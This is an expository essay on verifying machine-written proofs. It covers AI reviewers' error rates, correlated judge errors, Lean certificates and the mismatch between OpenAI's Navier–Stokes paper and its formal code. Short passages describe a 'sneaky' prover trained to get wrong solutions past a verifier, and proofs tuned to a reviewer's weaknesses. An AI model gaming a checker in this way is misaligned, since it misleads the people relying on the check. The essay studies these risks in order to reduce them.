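In 94 of its 95 wrong rejections, GPT-5.5 was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Of the 112 wrong proofs it accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument.

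An AI reviewer can also be right to reject a proof but wrong about why it fails. When Kong and colleagues also required the explanation to match the experts', GPT-5.5's success on wrong proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with an inadequate explanation. An author who repairs only what such a review mentions may leave the real error in place.

### Two tests on research in theoretical computer science

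The AI reviewer with the most impressive accuracy figure is given a published proof to compare with the new one, which an author rarely has. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer and 300 tasks built from papers at three leading theory conferences, STOC, FOCS and SODA. The reviewer makes four calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, and accepts a proof if at least three calls accept it. On 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, it agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time.

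Paparas and colleagues do not say how many of the reviewer's errors were wrong acceptances and how many were wrong rejections, and this makes a large difference. Suppose the reviewer's accuracy was exactly 90%, meaning ten errors on the 100 test proofs, and it is then used on a set of candidate proofs, a fifth of which are right. If all ten errors were wrong rejections, every proof it accepts would be right. If all ten were wrong acceptances, only 56% would be. It is also unclear whether the accuracy would hold on new proofs, because the paper calls the 100 proofs held out but also describes using an automatic tool to improve the reviewer's prompt on what seems to be the same set.

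*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI reviewer that checks proofs without a published proof for comparison, as is necessary for a new theorem. The benchmark has 398 theorems from 138 papers at STOC and COLT, a conference on learning theory. A preliminary step compares quoted results with their sources. Three separate GPT-5.5 sessions then see only the theorem statement and the submitted proof, and at least two must accept it. Yang and colleagues do not report how often this reviewer is wrong, and they point out that the figure from TCS-Bench does not validate it.

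They report that one author reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. If 20% of accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no wrong proofs about 11% of the time. The review also doesn't measure how often the sessions rejected correct proofs.

The low acceptance rates are some further evidence that the reviewer accepts few wrong proofs. When GPT-5.5 wrote one proof for each theorem without feedback, the reviewer accepted 13 of 398. Even if all 13 were wrong, that is only 3% of the proofs, whereas GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the wrong proofs in Kong and colleagues' sample. The vote and the stricter prompt may explain part of the difference, and many of the rejected proofs may have been obviously incomplete. But when right proofs are rare, wrong ones can still make up a large share of those accepted. If 2% of the proofs are right, and a reviewer accepts all of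 these and 1% of the wrong ones, about a third of the accepted proofs are wrong.

### Finding the faulty step

An author needs to know whether a proof contains an error and where it is. *FaithSieve* (2026) distinguishes binary accuracy from exact accuracy. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs for which the reviewer gives the right verdict. Exact accuracy also requires the reviewer to identify the first faulty step when a proof is wrong. Kong and colleagues argue against always looking for the first fault, because model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the fatal error. Their experts marked the first fatal error and listed repairable errors separately.

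*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tries to make errors easier to locate by rewriting the proof before checking it:

1. A model divides the proof into small blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical language.
2. It compares the blocks with the original and corrects discrepancies.
3. It checks each block separately, assuming that the results the block cites are correct.
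4. It combines the reports into a list of errors, with a strictness that the user chooses.

In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The model detected the difference when the earlier result was written out next to the lemma that used it.

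The rewriting helps, but many errors still get through. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports a test on 16 solutions from the second batch of First Proof, in which referees had identified 24 errors. One ordinary pass by GPT-5.5 found 54% of them. Checking block by block found 66%, and repeated runs raised this to 71%. About a quarter of the alleged errors matched nothing that the referees had reported. The sample also left out every solution on which the referees disagreed, so these were the clearer cases. The rewritten proof may also differ from the original, for example because the model has silently repaired a step.

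AI reviewers can miss simple errors inside a calculation. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate number into solutions of problems with a numerical answer. Three AI judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the unedited solutions and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. Two of the judges accepted far fewer solutions when only the final answer was wrong, but their acceptance rose again, to 25% and 54%, when the wrong value ran consistently through the whole solution. These two seem mainly to have checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. A proof has no final number, so these results may not carry over exactly, but they are a good reason to recalculate a proof's numbers by other means.

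AI reviewers can also be too strict. *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from recent papers, reports that AI judges tend to reject proofs over imprecisions that a human would consider minor. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which uses a simple formal notation, the most common mistake was finding errors in correct proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tries to limit such false alarms by having its system re-examine every step it has flagged. On 21 research proofs that experts had classified, the system failed to verify three of the valid ones. Whether a reviewer is too strict or too lenient evidently depends on the model, the prompt and the proofs, so an author should test it on a few proofs already known to be correct or incorrect before assuming either.

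### When the statement is false

Asking a model to prove a claim implies that the claim is true, and models often accept the implication. Paparas and colleagues cite BrokenMath, a benchmark that alters true statements into plausible false ones. Even leading models tried to prove the false versions between 29% and 70% of the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test built from the abstracts of research papers, in which a model passes if it recognizes that the altered statement is false or says that it cannot prove the statement.

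AI reviewers can make the same mistake. One algebra problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the supposed proofs zero, but AI judges rewarded them. Another problem asked for a proof that two conditions on minimum spanning trees are equivalent, although only one implies the other. Several models found a counterexample to the false direction, and the judges marked them down for not proving the equivalence.

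A false equivalence can look natural. If all edges of a connected graph have different weights, the graph has only one minimum spanning tree. The converse fails, because a path with two edges of weight 1 has only one spanning tree. To make an AI reviewer less likely to agree by default, a researcher can show the statement without its proof to a new session and ask for a proof or a counterexample, without revealing which answer they expect. A reviewer should see the proof only after that.

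### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of wrong proofs would both miss only 1% of them if their misses were independent. If they have the same miss rate m, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

probability that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each reviewer accepts a wrong proof with probability m = 0.1, both accept it with probability 1% when their misses are uncorrelated, 2.8% when the correlation is 0.2, and 10% when it is 1. In the last case, the second reviewer adds nothing. If a fifth of the candidate proofs are right and both reviewers accept all of these, a proof that passes both is right with probability 96%, 90% or 71%, respectively.

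The best estimates of ρ come from tasks other than proof. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges chose the better of two answers to each of 1,133 prompts. The average correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.206. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the ten judges provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. Any number of judges with this correlation would provide less evidence than five independent judges.

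Using a different model seems to help somewhat. In that study, the errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors on multiple-choice questions when they came from the same developer, had the same underlying architecture, or were individually more accurate. Two of the best models from rival companies may therefore share more blind spots than one would hope.

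Confidence is not a reliable warning sign either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 12 of one judge's most confident errors in grading answers to health questions and gave the same items to three language models. The models repeated the error in 32 of 36 verdicts, though only about ten would be expected if their errors were independent of the judge's.

Fewer measurements exist for proofs, but they show the same pattern. Kong and colleagues trained a reviewer and tested it on 94 proofs excluded from its training data. It accepted 81.4% of correct proofs and 23% of wrong ones. They then required eight passes to accept unanimously. If the passes had been independent, the reviewer would have accepted fewer than one wrong proof in 100,000, but also only 19% of correct ones. It actually accepted 15% of wrong proofs and 79.4% of correct ones, because the eight passes mostly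 repeated the same verdict. In the First Proof test, repeating the ordinary GPT-5.5 review likewise found almost no additional errors.

A model's review of its own proof is especially uninformative. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs in Paparas and colleagues' experiments, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so taking a vote among them adds little. Critiques by a different model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, separated right proofs from wrong ones fairly well. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong proof, the right one gets the better rating about 85% to 90% of the time. But both models came from Google, and the Gemini-based grader, not people, labeled the proofs right or wrong, so the experiment would not reveal errors that all three tend to miss.

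Yang and colleagues compared reviewers from different companies by having Claude Opus 4.8 regrade the proofs. For eight model configurations, the number of theorems with an accepted proof changed by at most six. The reviewers may still have accepted different proofs, and a proof they both accepted could still be wrong. The number fell by 12 for two of the four more elaborate systems the researchers built around GPT-5.5, from 84 to 72 and from 96 to 84. One possible reason is that these systems had revised their proofs in response to GPT-5.5's criticism, which may have fitted the proofs to that model's weaknesses.

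*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* cites Dang and colleagues, who describe a similar failure they call a "Cognitive Well," in which the grader keeps missing the same basic mistake in a whole family of candidate proofs. To address it, they extracted individual lemmas and checked them in a new session. An author can do something similar by keeping one model out of the dialogue until the final review.

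### Errors that experts had overlooked

AI reviewers also find errors that a paper's authors missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* includes a test on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had posted them online and later announced a correction. The papers contained 109 known errors, and GPT-5.4 mini, a relatively small model, found roughly 60% of them over eight runs. Some corrected versions may have been in its training data, and it also raised several other objections per paper, some of which may have been valid. Still, a review before posting could have spared many of these authors a public correction.

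Google tried this on a larger scale before the submission deadline for STOC 2026. Authors could send their papers to a tool based on Gemini and receive comments within 24 hours. According to Google Research's report of December 2025, authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. More than 120 participants answered a survey, and 97% of them found the feedback helpful. One author reported that the tool had found a simple bug the team had overlooked for months, and that the bug made the whole proof incorrect.

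The survey measures satisfaction among people who chose to answer, and "helpful" can refer to catching a misspelt variable as well as a fatal error. It doesn't show how many errors the tool missed. The miss rate matters when the reviewer finds nothing, but an author can benefit from a specific objection without knowing it. For example, if the reviewer claims that an inequality in line 14 points the wrong way, the author can check that line.

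### Proofs written for weaker checkers

Another approach is to train the model that writes the proof, so that its errors are easier to see. In a prover–verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, one model learns to produce answers that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to large language models and grade-school mathematics problems. They repeated three kinds of training:

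1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which supplies harder examples for the verifier's next round.

As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, whereas training only for correct answers made solutions harder to check. But the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

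The method is hard to extend to research proofs. The training program can check solutions to grade-school problems against known answers, but there is no answer key for new theorems. If the program used an AI reviewer instead, it would reward incorrect proofs that the reviewer accepted.

Rewriting a finished proof in blocks avoids this problem, since it requires no new training. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* also suggests training models to write in blocks from the start. It predicts that this would be much easier for them than finding correct proofs, but does not test this.

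## What a Lean certificate does and does not settle

Unlike an AI reviewer, which can miss a false step anywhere in a proof, Lean's kernel hardly ever misses one, because it applies a fixed list of rules to a proof with every step written out. But the proof it checks is code, usually written by a model, and the researcher plans to publish a paper in English. The researcher therefore has to find out how much of the paper the code covers.

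### How Lean accepts a proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use a small theorem as an example: x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1. One way to state and prove it in Lean is:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
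```

The first two lines are the statement, and the other three are the proof. The proof rewrites the polynomial as (x − 1)²(x + 1), then uses the facts that a square is never negative and that x + 1 ≥ 0 when x ≥ −1. The tactics `ring` and `linarith` are programs that search for proofs of routine identities and inequalities.

Lean processes the code in three stages:

1. It works out what each symbol in the statement means, for example that `^` is a power of a real number.
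2. It runs the tactics, which build a complete proof with every step present.
3. The kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and theorems it has already checked.

If a faulty tactic builds a wrong proof at the second stage, the kernel rejects it at the third. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the much larger programs that search for proofs.

A user who has not yet proved a step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then gives a warning but treats the step as proved, so a file can compile with its hardest lemma unproved. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual standard as code that compiles with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom its proof depends on, including the one that `sorry` adds. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, one of which is a form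 of the axiom of choice.

### What the author still has to check

Four things remain for the author to check: the formal statement, the definitions behind it, the axioms and the software.

A claim can be misstated in Lean just as it can in English. The faulty linear-time claim, in which each n has its own constant, becomes `∀ n ≥ 1, ∃ C, T n ≤ C * n`, and a model can prove it in one line by choosing C = T(n). Contradictory hypotheses are also a danger because any conclusion follows from them. An author can rule them out by having the model formalize one example that satisfies all the hypotheses.

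The definitions can be harder to check, because most of them are in other files. The false theorem about hashing assumed only that the hash values were pairwise independent. Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean, uses `IndepFun` for two independent random quantities and `iIndepFun` for a mutually independent family. A model that used `iIndepFun` could give a valid proof of a true theorem with a stronger assumption than the author's, and the author might not notice the extra letter.

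Lean's functions must also return a value for every input, so Mathlib supplies default values where a mathematician would call an expression undefined. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, and for real numbers, 1/0 is 0. Bastounis and colleagues constructed an example where a default hides a mistake. A text defines n as the least natural number for which x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. But Mathlib's function for the least element returns 0 when the set is empty, so the Lean version has n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the claim.

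An author could expose this mistake by asking for a proof that the set is not empty. Short test lemmas like this are probably the most practical way to audit a definition. A formal definition should give the right value on an example the author can work out by hand and exclude an object the author knows does not qualify. Such tests matter even more for a shared library. If Mathlib contained a mistranslated definition, later theorems that used it would still be valid in Lean but would be about the wrong object.

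One command lists the axioms a proof depends on. Any unfamiliar entry needs an explanation, since a user can declare any claim as an axiom, including the theorem itself. To check the software, the author can compile the published files on another computer, using the versions of Lean and Mathlib that the project specifies. The kernel could have a bug, but running a separately written checker on the same proof makes it much less likely that a bug goes unnoticed.

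### Why a search favours easier statements

When a model writes both the statement and the proof, it usually keeps revising until Lean accepts the result. This favours mistranslations that make the theorem easier to prove. Suppose that 5% of a model's formal statements are mistranslations of this kind, and that the model can prove 90% of them but only 10% of the rest, which are faithful. In 1,000 attempts, Lean then accepts 45 proofs of wrong statements and 95 proofs of faithful ones, so about a third of the accepted proofs are of the wrong theorem.

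A project at Meta shows how badly a large translation can go. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Jack McCarthy checked a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and concluded that the proofs seemed to cover exactly what Mathlib already contained. Meta had tested the translations for faithfulness, but other AI systems did most of the testing.

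These comments cover only a small part of the 26 books, but they show that a library can compile and pass AI review while containing statements that a specialist immediately rejects. The Ramanujan Challenge had a similar problem on a smaller scale.

### A valid Lean proof from a wrong argument

A person can prevent this by writing the formal statement and not letting the model change it. The model is still free to change the proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1 together with a wrong proof:

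1. The roots are −1, with multiplicity two, and 1, with multiplicity one, so the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)².
2. Both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1, so the product is nonnegative.

Both steps are false. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the product in the first step equals −1. The second step would fail even if the factorization were right, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

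They asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in place of the wrong ones in the prose. ChatGPT could hardly have kept the error, since Lean does not accept a wrong factorization. But someone who heard only that Lean had accepted a formalization of the proof might conclude that the prose was correct.

The Lean proof can also differ from the prose proof when the prose proof is correct. In another of their examples, the theorem is that the trace of A² is nonnegative for every real symmetric matrix A. The prose proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, so that the trace becomes a sum of squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof keeps the original basis and writes the trace as the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, each of which equals aᵢⱼ² because A is symmetric.

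An author who wants Lean to test the prose can ask the model for a separate lemma for every claim in the text, exactly as written. The model would then be unable to prove the false claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the failure would lead the author to the error.

A model can also translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check the translation and compare it with the original argument. The objection is fair if the author wants to keep the original text. An author willing to discard it could read the translation line by line and publish that instead, with the advantage of starting from an argument that works.

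### The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that a fluid initially at rest can reach unbounded speed in finite time under a smooth force. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean formalization on 8 September. Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with the closest theorems in the Lean code, and neither matched.

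The first is in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a smooth function F of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that has period 1 in each variable and average value zero. Let φ be the function with average value zero that solves

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F.

The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m by the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean version requires the derivatives of F up to order m + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker and easier to prove than the written one because it assumes more to reach the same kind of conclusion.

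The paper's count is short enough to check by hand. Write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k = (k₁, k₂) made up of two whole numbers:

1. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
2. Solving for φ divides that size by a constant times (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which may be close to zero. Multiplying this divisor by (√2 + 1)k₁ − k₂ gives k₁² + 2k₁k₂ − k₂². This is a whole number, and it is not zero unless k is, because √2 is irrational. The divisor is therefore at least a constant divided by 1 + |k|, so the division costs one power of 1 + |k|.
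3. Taking m derivatives of φ costs m more powers, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3.
4. In two dimensions, the sum of (1 + |k|)^−3 over all frequencies is finite, so the derivatives of φ are bounded.

The Lean proof also loses one power in the division, then applies a general lemma that uses four more derivatives, for a total of m + 5. So the paper's estimate appears to be correct, but the evidence for this is the calculation above, since the Lean code proves only a weaker result.

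The second mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions of the equations are the same, the paper bounds a term involving the difference between their pressures. Its bound depends only on B, a measure of how large the difference between the velocities is within a region of radius about R. The Lean bound also depends on A, a measure of how quickly that difference varies in space, and there is no easy way to derive the paper's bound from the Lean bound.

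The two proofs of this bound differ too. The paper cites a published theorem about the operators that relate pressure to velocity, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators and compensates with an extra derivative. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time rather than at almost every time, as in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual comparison as delicate and very time-consuming. But when they asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in each estimate, it described both mismatches, taking just over three minutes for each. At that speed, an author could ask about every lemma, though a model that finds no discrepancy may have missed one.

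### What follows for the theorem and the paper

Lean has not checked the paper's argument at these two places, and readers cannot assume that it has checked the argument elsewhere. This does not imply that the theorem is false. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether OpenAI's prose proof is correct.

Their further claim that this kind of verification may offer no confidence in the original argument seems too strong as a general rule. Suppose an author thinks a prose proof has a 50% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being a wrong proof of a true theorem, and a 25% chance of being a proof of a false one. A valid certificate for the theorem eliminates the last possibility, so the chance that the prose is right rises to 67%. That increase is useful, but much smaller than a full check would provide.

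The distinction matters because few people, if any, have checked the paper itself. In September, Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page proof, "certainly not on the human side". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Their belief probably comes mostly from the formalization, which Quanta Magazine gives as the reason for confidence in the result.

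According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible, since OpenAI had already reported that an internal system found the proof and that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalized it. But OpenAI effectively concedes the main point with this reply, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked a different one from the one in the paper. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, similarly told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the code reflects a real solution that differs from the paper's.

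### Whether faithful translation is harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They describe the task as harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program eventually stops), which no program can solve for all programs.

Their proof extends the example of the missing least number. Let p be a polynomial with integer coefficients, and let n be the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. A text that uses n makes sense only if such a number exists. They require a faithful translator to translate the text if n exists and to refuse if it does not. The argument then has three steps:

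1. For every program there is a polynomial p, with nine unknowns x₁ to x₉, for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem.
2. The least number therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. Deciding that question for every program is impossible even for a machine that can answer any halting question. Such a machine could try the inputs one at a time and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if there is one. If the program halts on every input, this search never ends.

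The more times a definition alternates between "for every" and "there exists", the harder the problems it can lead to, with no upper bound on the difficulty. Here, "any computational problem" means any problem that a program can solve by taking a fixed number of successive limits. The halting problem needs one limit, since a program can run the other program and output "no" unless it stops, then switch to "yes", so the answers eventually settle on the right one.

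The theorem seems to have little bearing on actual papers. It concerns a translator that must be right about every possible text, whereas an author has one text to translate. Mathematicians also normally prove that an object exists before they use it, and the model can translate that proof along with everything else. If the proof is missing, the model can report this as a gap in the paper without determining whether the object exists.

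Much of the difficulty also comes from how Bastounis and colleagues define a faithful translation. They require the translator to refuse whenever n does not exist, so any translator, human or AI, must decide a mathematical question that the text left open. Lean allows a user to make the existence of n a hypothesis instead, which gives a theorem of the form "if there is such an n, then …". This arguably keeps the meaning of the text, and nobody has to solve the halting problem to write it.

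Undecidability does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof either. The difference between m + 4 and m + 5 comes from an ordinary choice between two lemmas, and anyone who compares the two statements can see it. The theorem does rule out a tool that gives the right yes-or-no answer for every text, so a trustworthy tool would sometimes have to answer "don't know", as a careful referee does.

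### Three ways to combine Lean with reading

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had a Lean certificate for their proof before they could explain it. The proof shows that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down in finite time under a smooth force. They obtained it on 15 August 2026, with a great deal of help from language models, and had verified it in Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first machine-written version the worst proof he had ever read. The two then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable.

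They released the result in early September, sooner than they had wanted, and Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the write-up. They held back a further result about a modified form of the Navier–Stokes equations, partly because the Lean verification had not finished.

Getting the certificate first makes it unlikely that someone will spend weeks trying to understand a proof of a false theorem. This works best for specialists, who can tell whether the formal statement is the intended one. Eric Vergo could not be sure of this for his result on Chebyshev polynomials. In August, even Buckmaster and Alpöge could have claimed only that their theorem was true, because they could not yet explain why.

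Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, ties the Lean code to the text step by step. The paper compares two ways of describing a word x of length n. ZLC(x) is the size of the smallest program that builds x by interleaving shorter words. ARC(x) is the size of the smallest description that copies symbols from one evenly spaced set of positions to a later one. The upper bound is

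ARC(x) ≤ 2n^(1/4) × ZLC(x),

and a matching lower bound shows that no exponent below 1/4 would work for every word.

AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. Every numbered definition, statement and proof step of the paper's own development has a formal counterpart that uses only the standard axioms, except for some comparisons in one remark that rest on cited results. A file in the code repository lists the counterparts and describes how their form differs from the text, such as where they use an explicit constant instead of O-notation. Mayer read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

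A list like this is a good answer to the problem that Bastounis and colleagues describe. It should include a discrepancy such as m + 4 against m + 5, provided that whoever compiled it noticed. Mayer reports checking only the main statements, so the comparison of the smaller ones may still depend on the AI agents. Readers also have to look up most of the cited results themselves, because the Lean code includes only a few and takes others as hypotheses.

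The definitions of ARC and ZLC deserve particular attention because they are specific to this line of research. One possible test is the paper's example, in which interleaving abc, AB and 1234 gives aA1bB2c because the process stops at the first missing symbol. Having both bounds also gives some protection against a mistaken definition. If the mistake made ARC too small, the upper bound would be easier to prove, but the lower bound would be harder to prove and perhaps false.

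*The I₃₃₂₂ quantum value is attained spatially but not in finite dimension* (Douglas, 2026) proves that no finite-dimensional quantum system achieves the highest possible I₃₃₂₂ score but that an infinite-dimensional one does. I₃₃₂₂ is a score for two players who share a quantum system and cannot communicate, where each player chooses among three measurements with two outcomes. Lean and exact arithmetic check only certain numerical and finite facts, and the paper states that the complete analytic proof has not been formalized.

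The project's history shows the risk. Douglas withdrew a first version in August 2026, one day after releasing it, because an exact calculation had refuted a number that the construction depended on. The next month he replaced an argument in a rebuilt version about how quickly the dimension must grow as the score approaches its maximum. The old argument had assumed, without proof, that certain components could be matched in pairs, and the earlier Lean files did not cover that step. The stated growth rate did not change, but its new proof has not been formalized either.

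Selective formalization therefore helps most when it covers the steps most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, a 1,000-step proof with ten hard steps had a 35% chance of being sound. Formalizing all 990 easy steps would raise that chance to only 39%, while formalizing the ten hard ones would raise it to 91%. Finite calculations are often the easiest part to formalize, so an author who starts with them may produce a long Lean file but barely reduce the risk of error.

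### What formalization costs

Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing machine-checkable proofs was extremely tedious until very recently. It can now take days or even hours. OpenAI reports that its agents needed about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and that the formalization took another 17. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof verified within a week. Vergo's project took roughly 100 hours of running time.

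These figures are hard to compare. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, but OpenAI does not say how many worked on the formalization. Seventeen hours at that scale could be far beyond an ordinary author's budget. Those 17 hours also produced only a proof of the theorem, and translating the paper faithfully would have taken more work.

Published prices are even scarcer. According to Science News, OpenAI researchers estimated that running the agents cost millions of dollars, but there is no separate figure for Lean. The estimate is consistent with the roughly 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, that the agents produced across all the problems they tried, which would cost $3 million at an assumed $10 per million tokens. Most of that effort presumably went into finding proofs.

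The author also has to spend time on checking, and how much depends on what they want the certificate to cover. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem fits on a line or two of Lean and involves only whole numbers and powers, so an author who just wants to know whether it is true can check the statement in minutes. Comparing the whole formalization with a written proof would take about 2,200 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, if one line in a hundred belonged to a statement or definition that needed comparison and each of those lines took a minute.

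## Proofs too long or too foreign for one person to check

An author may be unable to check a machine-written proof in full. Comparing its Lean code with the paper may be too much for one person. Some proofs have more pages than a person could read carefully in a year, and others depend on a field the author never studied. The author can then publish after a partial check, share the checking with a group, or leave it to the wider research community.

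### What a full check costs

A rough estimate of the time is

days for a full check ≈ P/r + S × s + B,

where P is the number of pages, r the pages the checker reads in a day, S the number of cited results to look up, s the days each of these takes, and B the days spent learning missing background. The table assumes four cited results for every ten pages. A specialist reads two pages a day, needs half a day per cited result and has no background to learn. A newcomer reads one page a day, needs two days per cited result and spends 60 days on background.

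| Proof and checker | Reading | Cited results | Background | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages, specialist | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 pages, newcomer | 10 | 8 | 60 | 78 |
| 100 pages, specialist | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| 100 pages, newcomer | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 |

The newcomer takes 11 times as long as the specialist over the short proof but only about 3.4 times as long over the long one, because the newcomer learns the background only once. The rates are guesses, but missing background will usually be the main obstacle to checking a short proof, whereas a very long proof is hard for anyone. Length can also slow the reader down, because a definition on page 12 may matter again on page 300, after the reader has forgotten its conditions.

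A modular proof, whose parts use one another only through clearly stated results, is easier to divide among several readers. They can work at the same time, and a repair inside one part does not force anyone to reread the others. Each reader may also need less background, since someone checking a part that only uses a theorem from number theory does not have to follow the theorem's proof. At least one person still has to compare what each part proves with what the other parts use. Otherwise, a lemma that is slightly too weak can seem fine both to the person who checks its proof and to the person who checks its use.

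If five experts each check a different fifth of a proof, every step has had a careful reader, but each expert relies on the others' word for the remaining four fifths.

### 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use the theory to describe elementary particles, but mathematicians want a proof that it is rigorously defined. The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to the Hindustan Times, and OpenAI has not released it. A committee of five physicists has the proof and has said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. The technology site Enter reports that David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, leads the review.

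If one person reads two pages a day, the reading alone would take about 574 working days, or two and a half years at 230 working days a year. Five people dividing the pages evenly would need about 115 days each, and fifty would need fewer than twelve. Keeping the proof private therefore rules out the easiest way to shorten the check, which is to divide the pages among many readers.

The committee still has a reasonable motive for waiting. A reader can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, but has to read all of it before accepting it. If the proof is wrong, fifty outside readers could together spend hundreds of days on it before one of them found the error.

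Referees faced a similar task with a human proof in 1998, when Thomas Hales announced that he had proved the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. His proof consisted of roughly 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. In 2003 the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but had not been able to check all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either.

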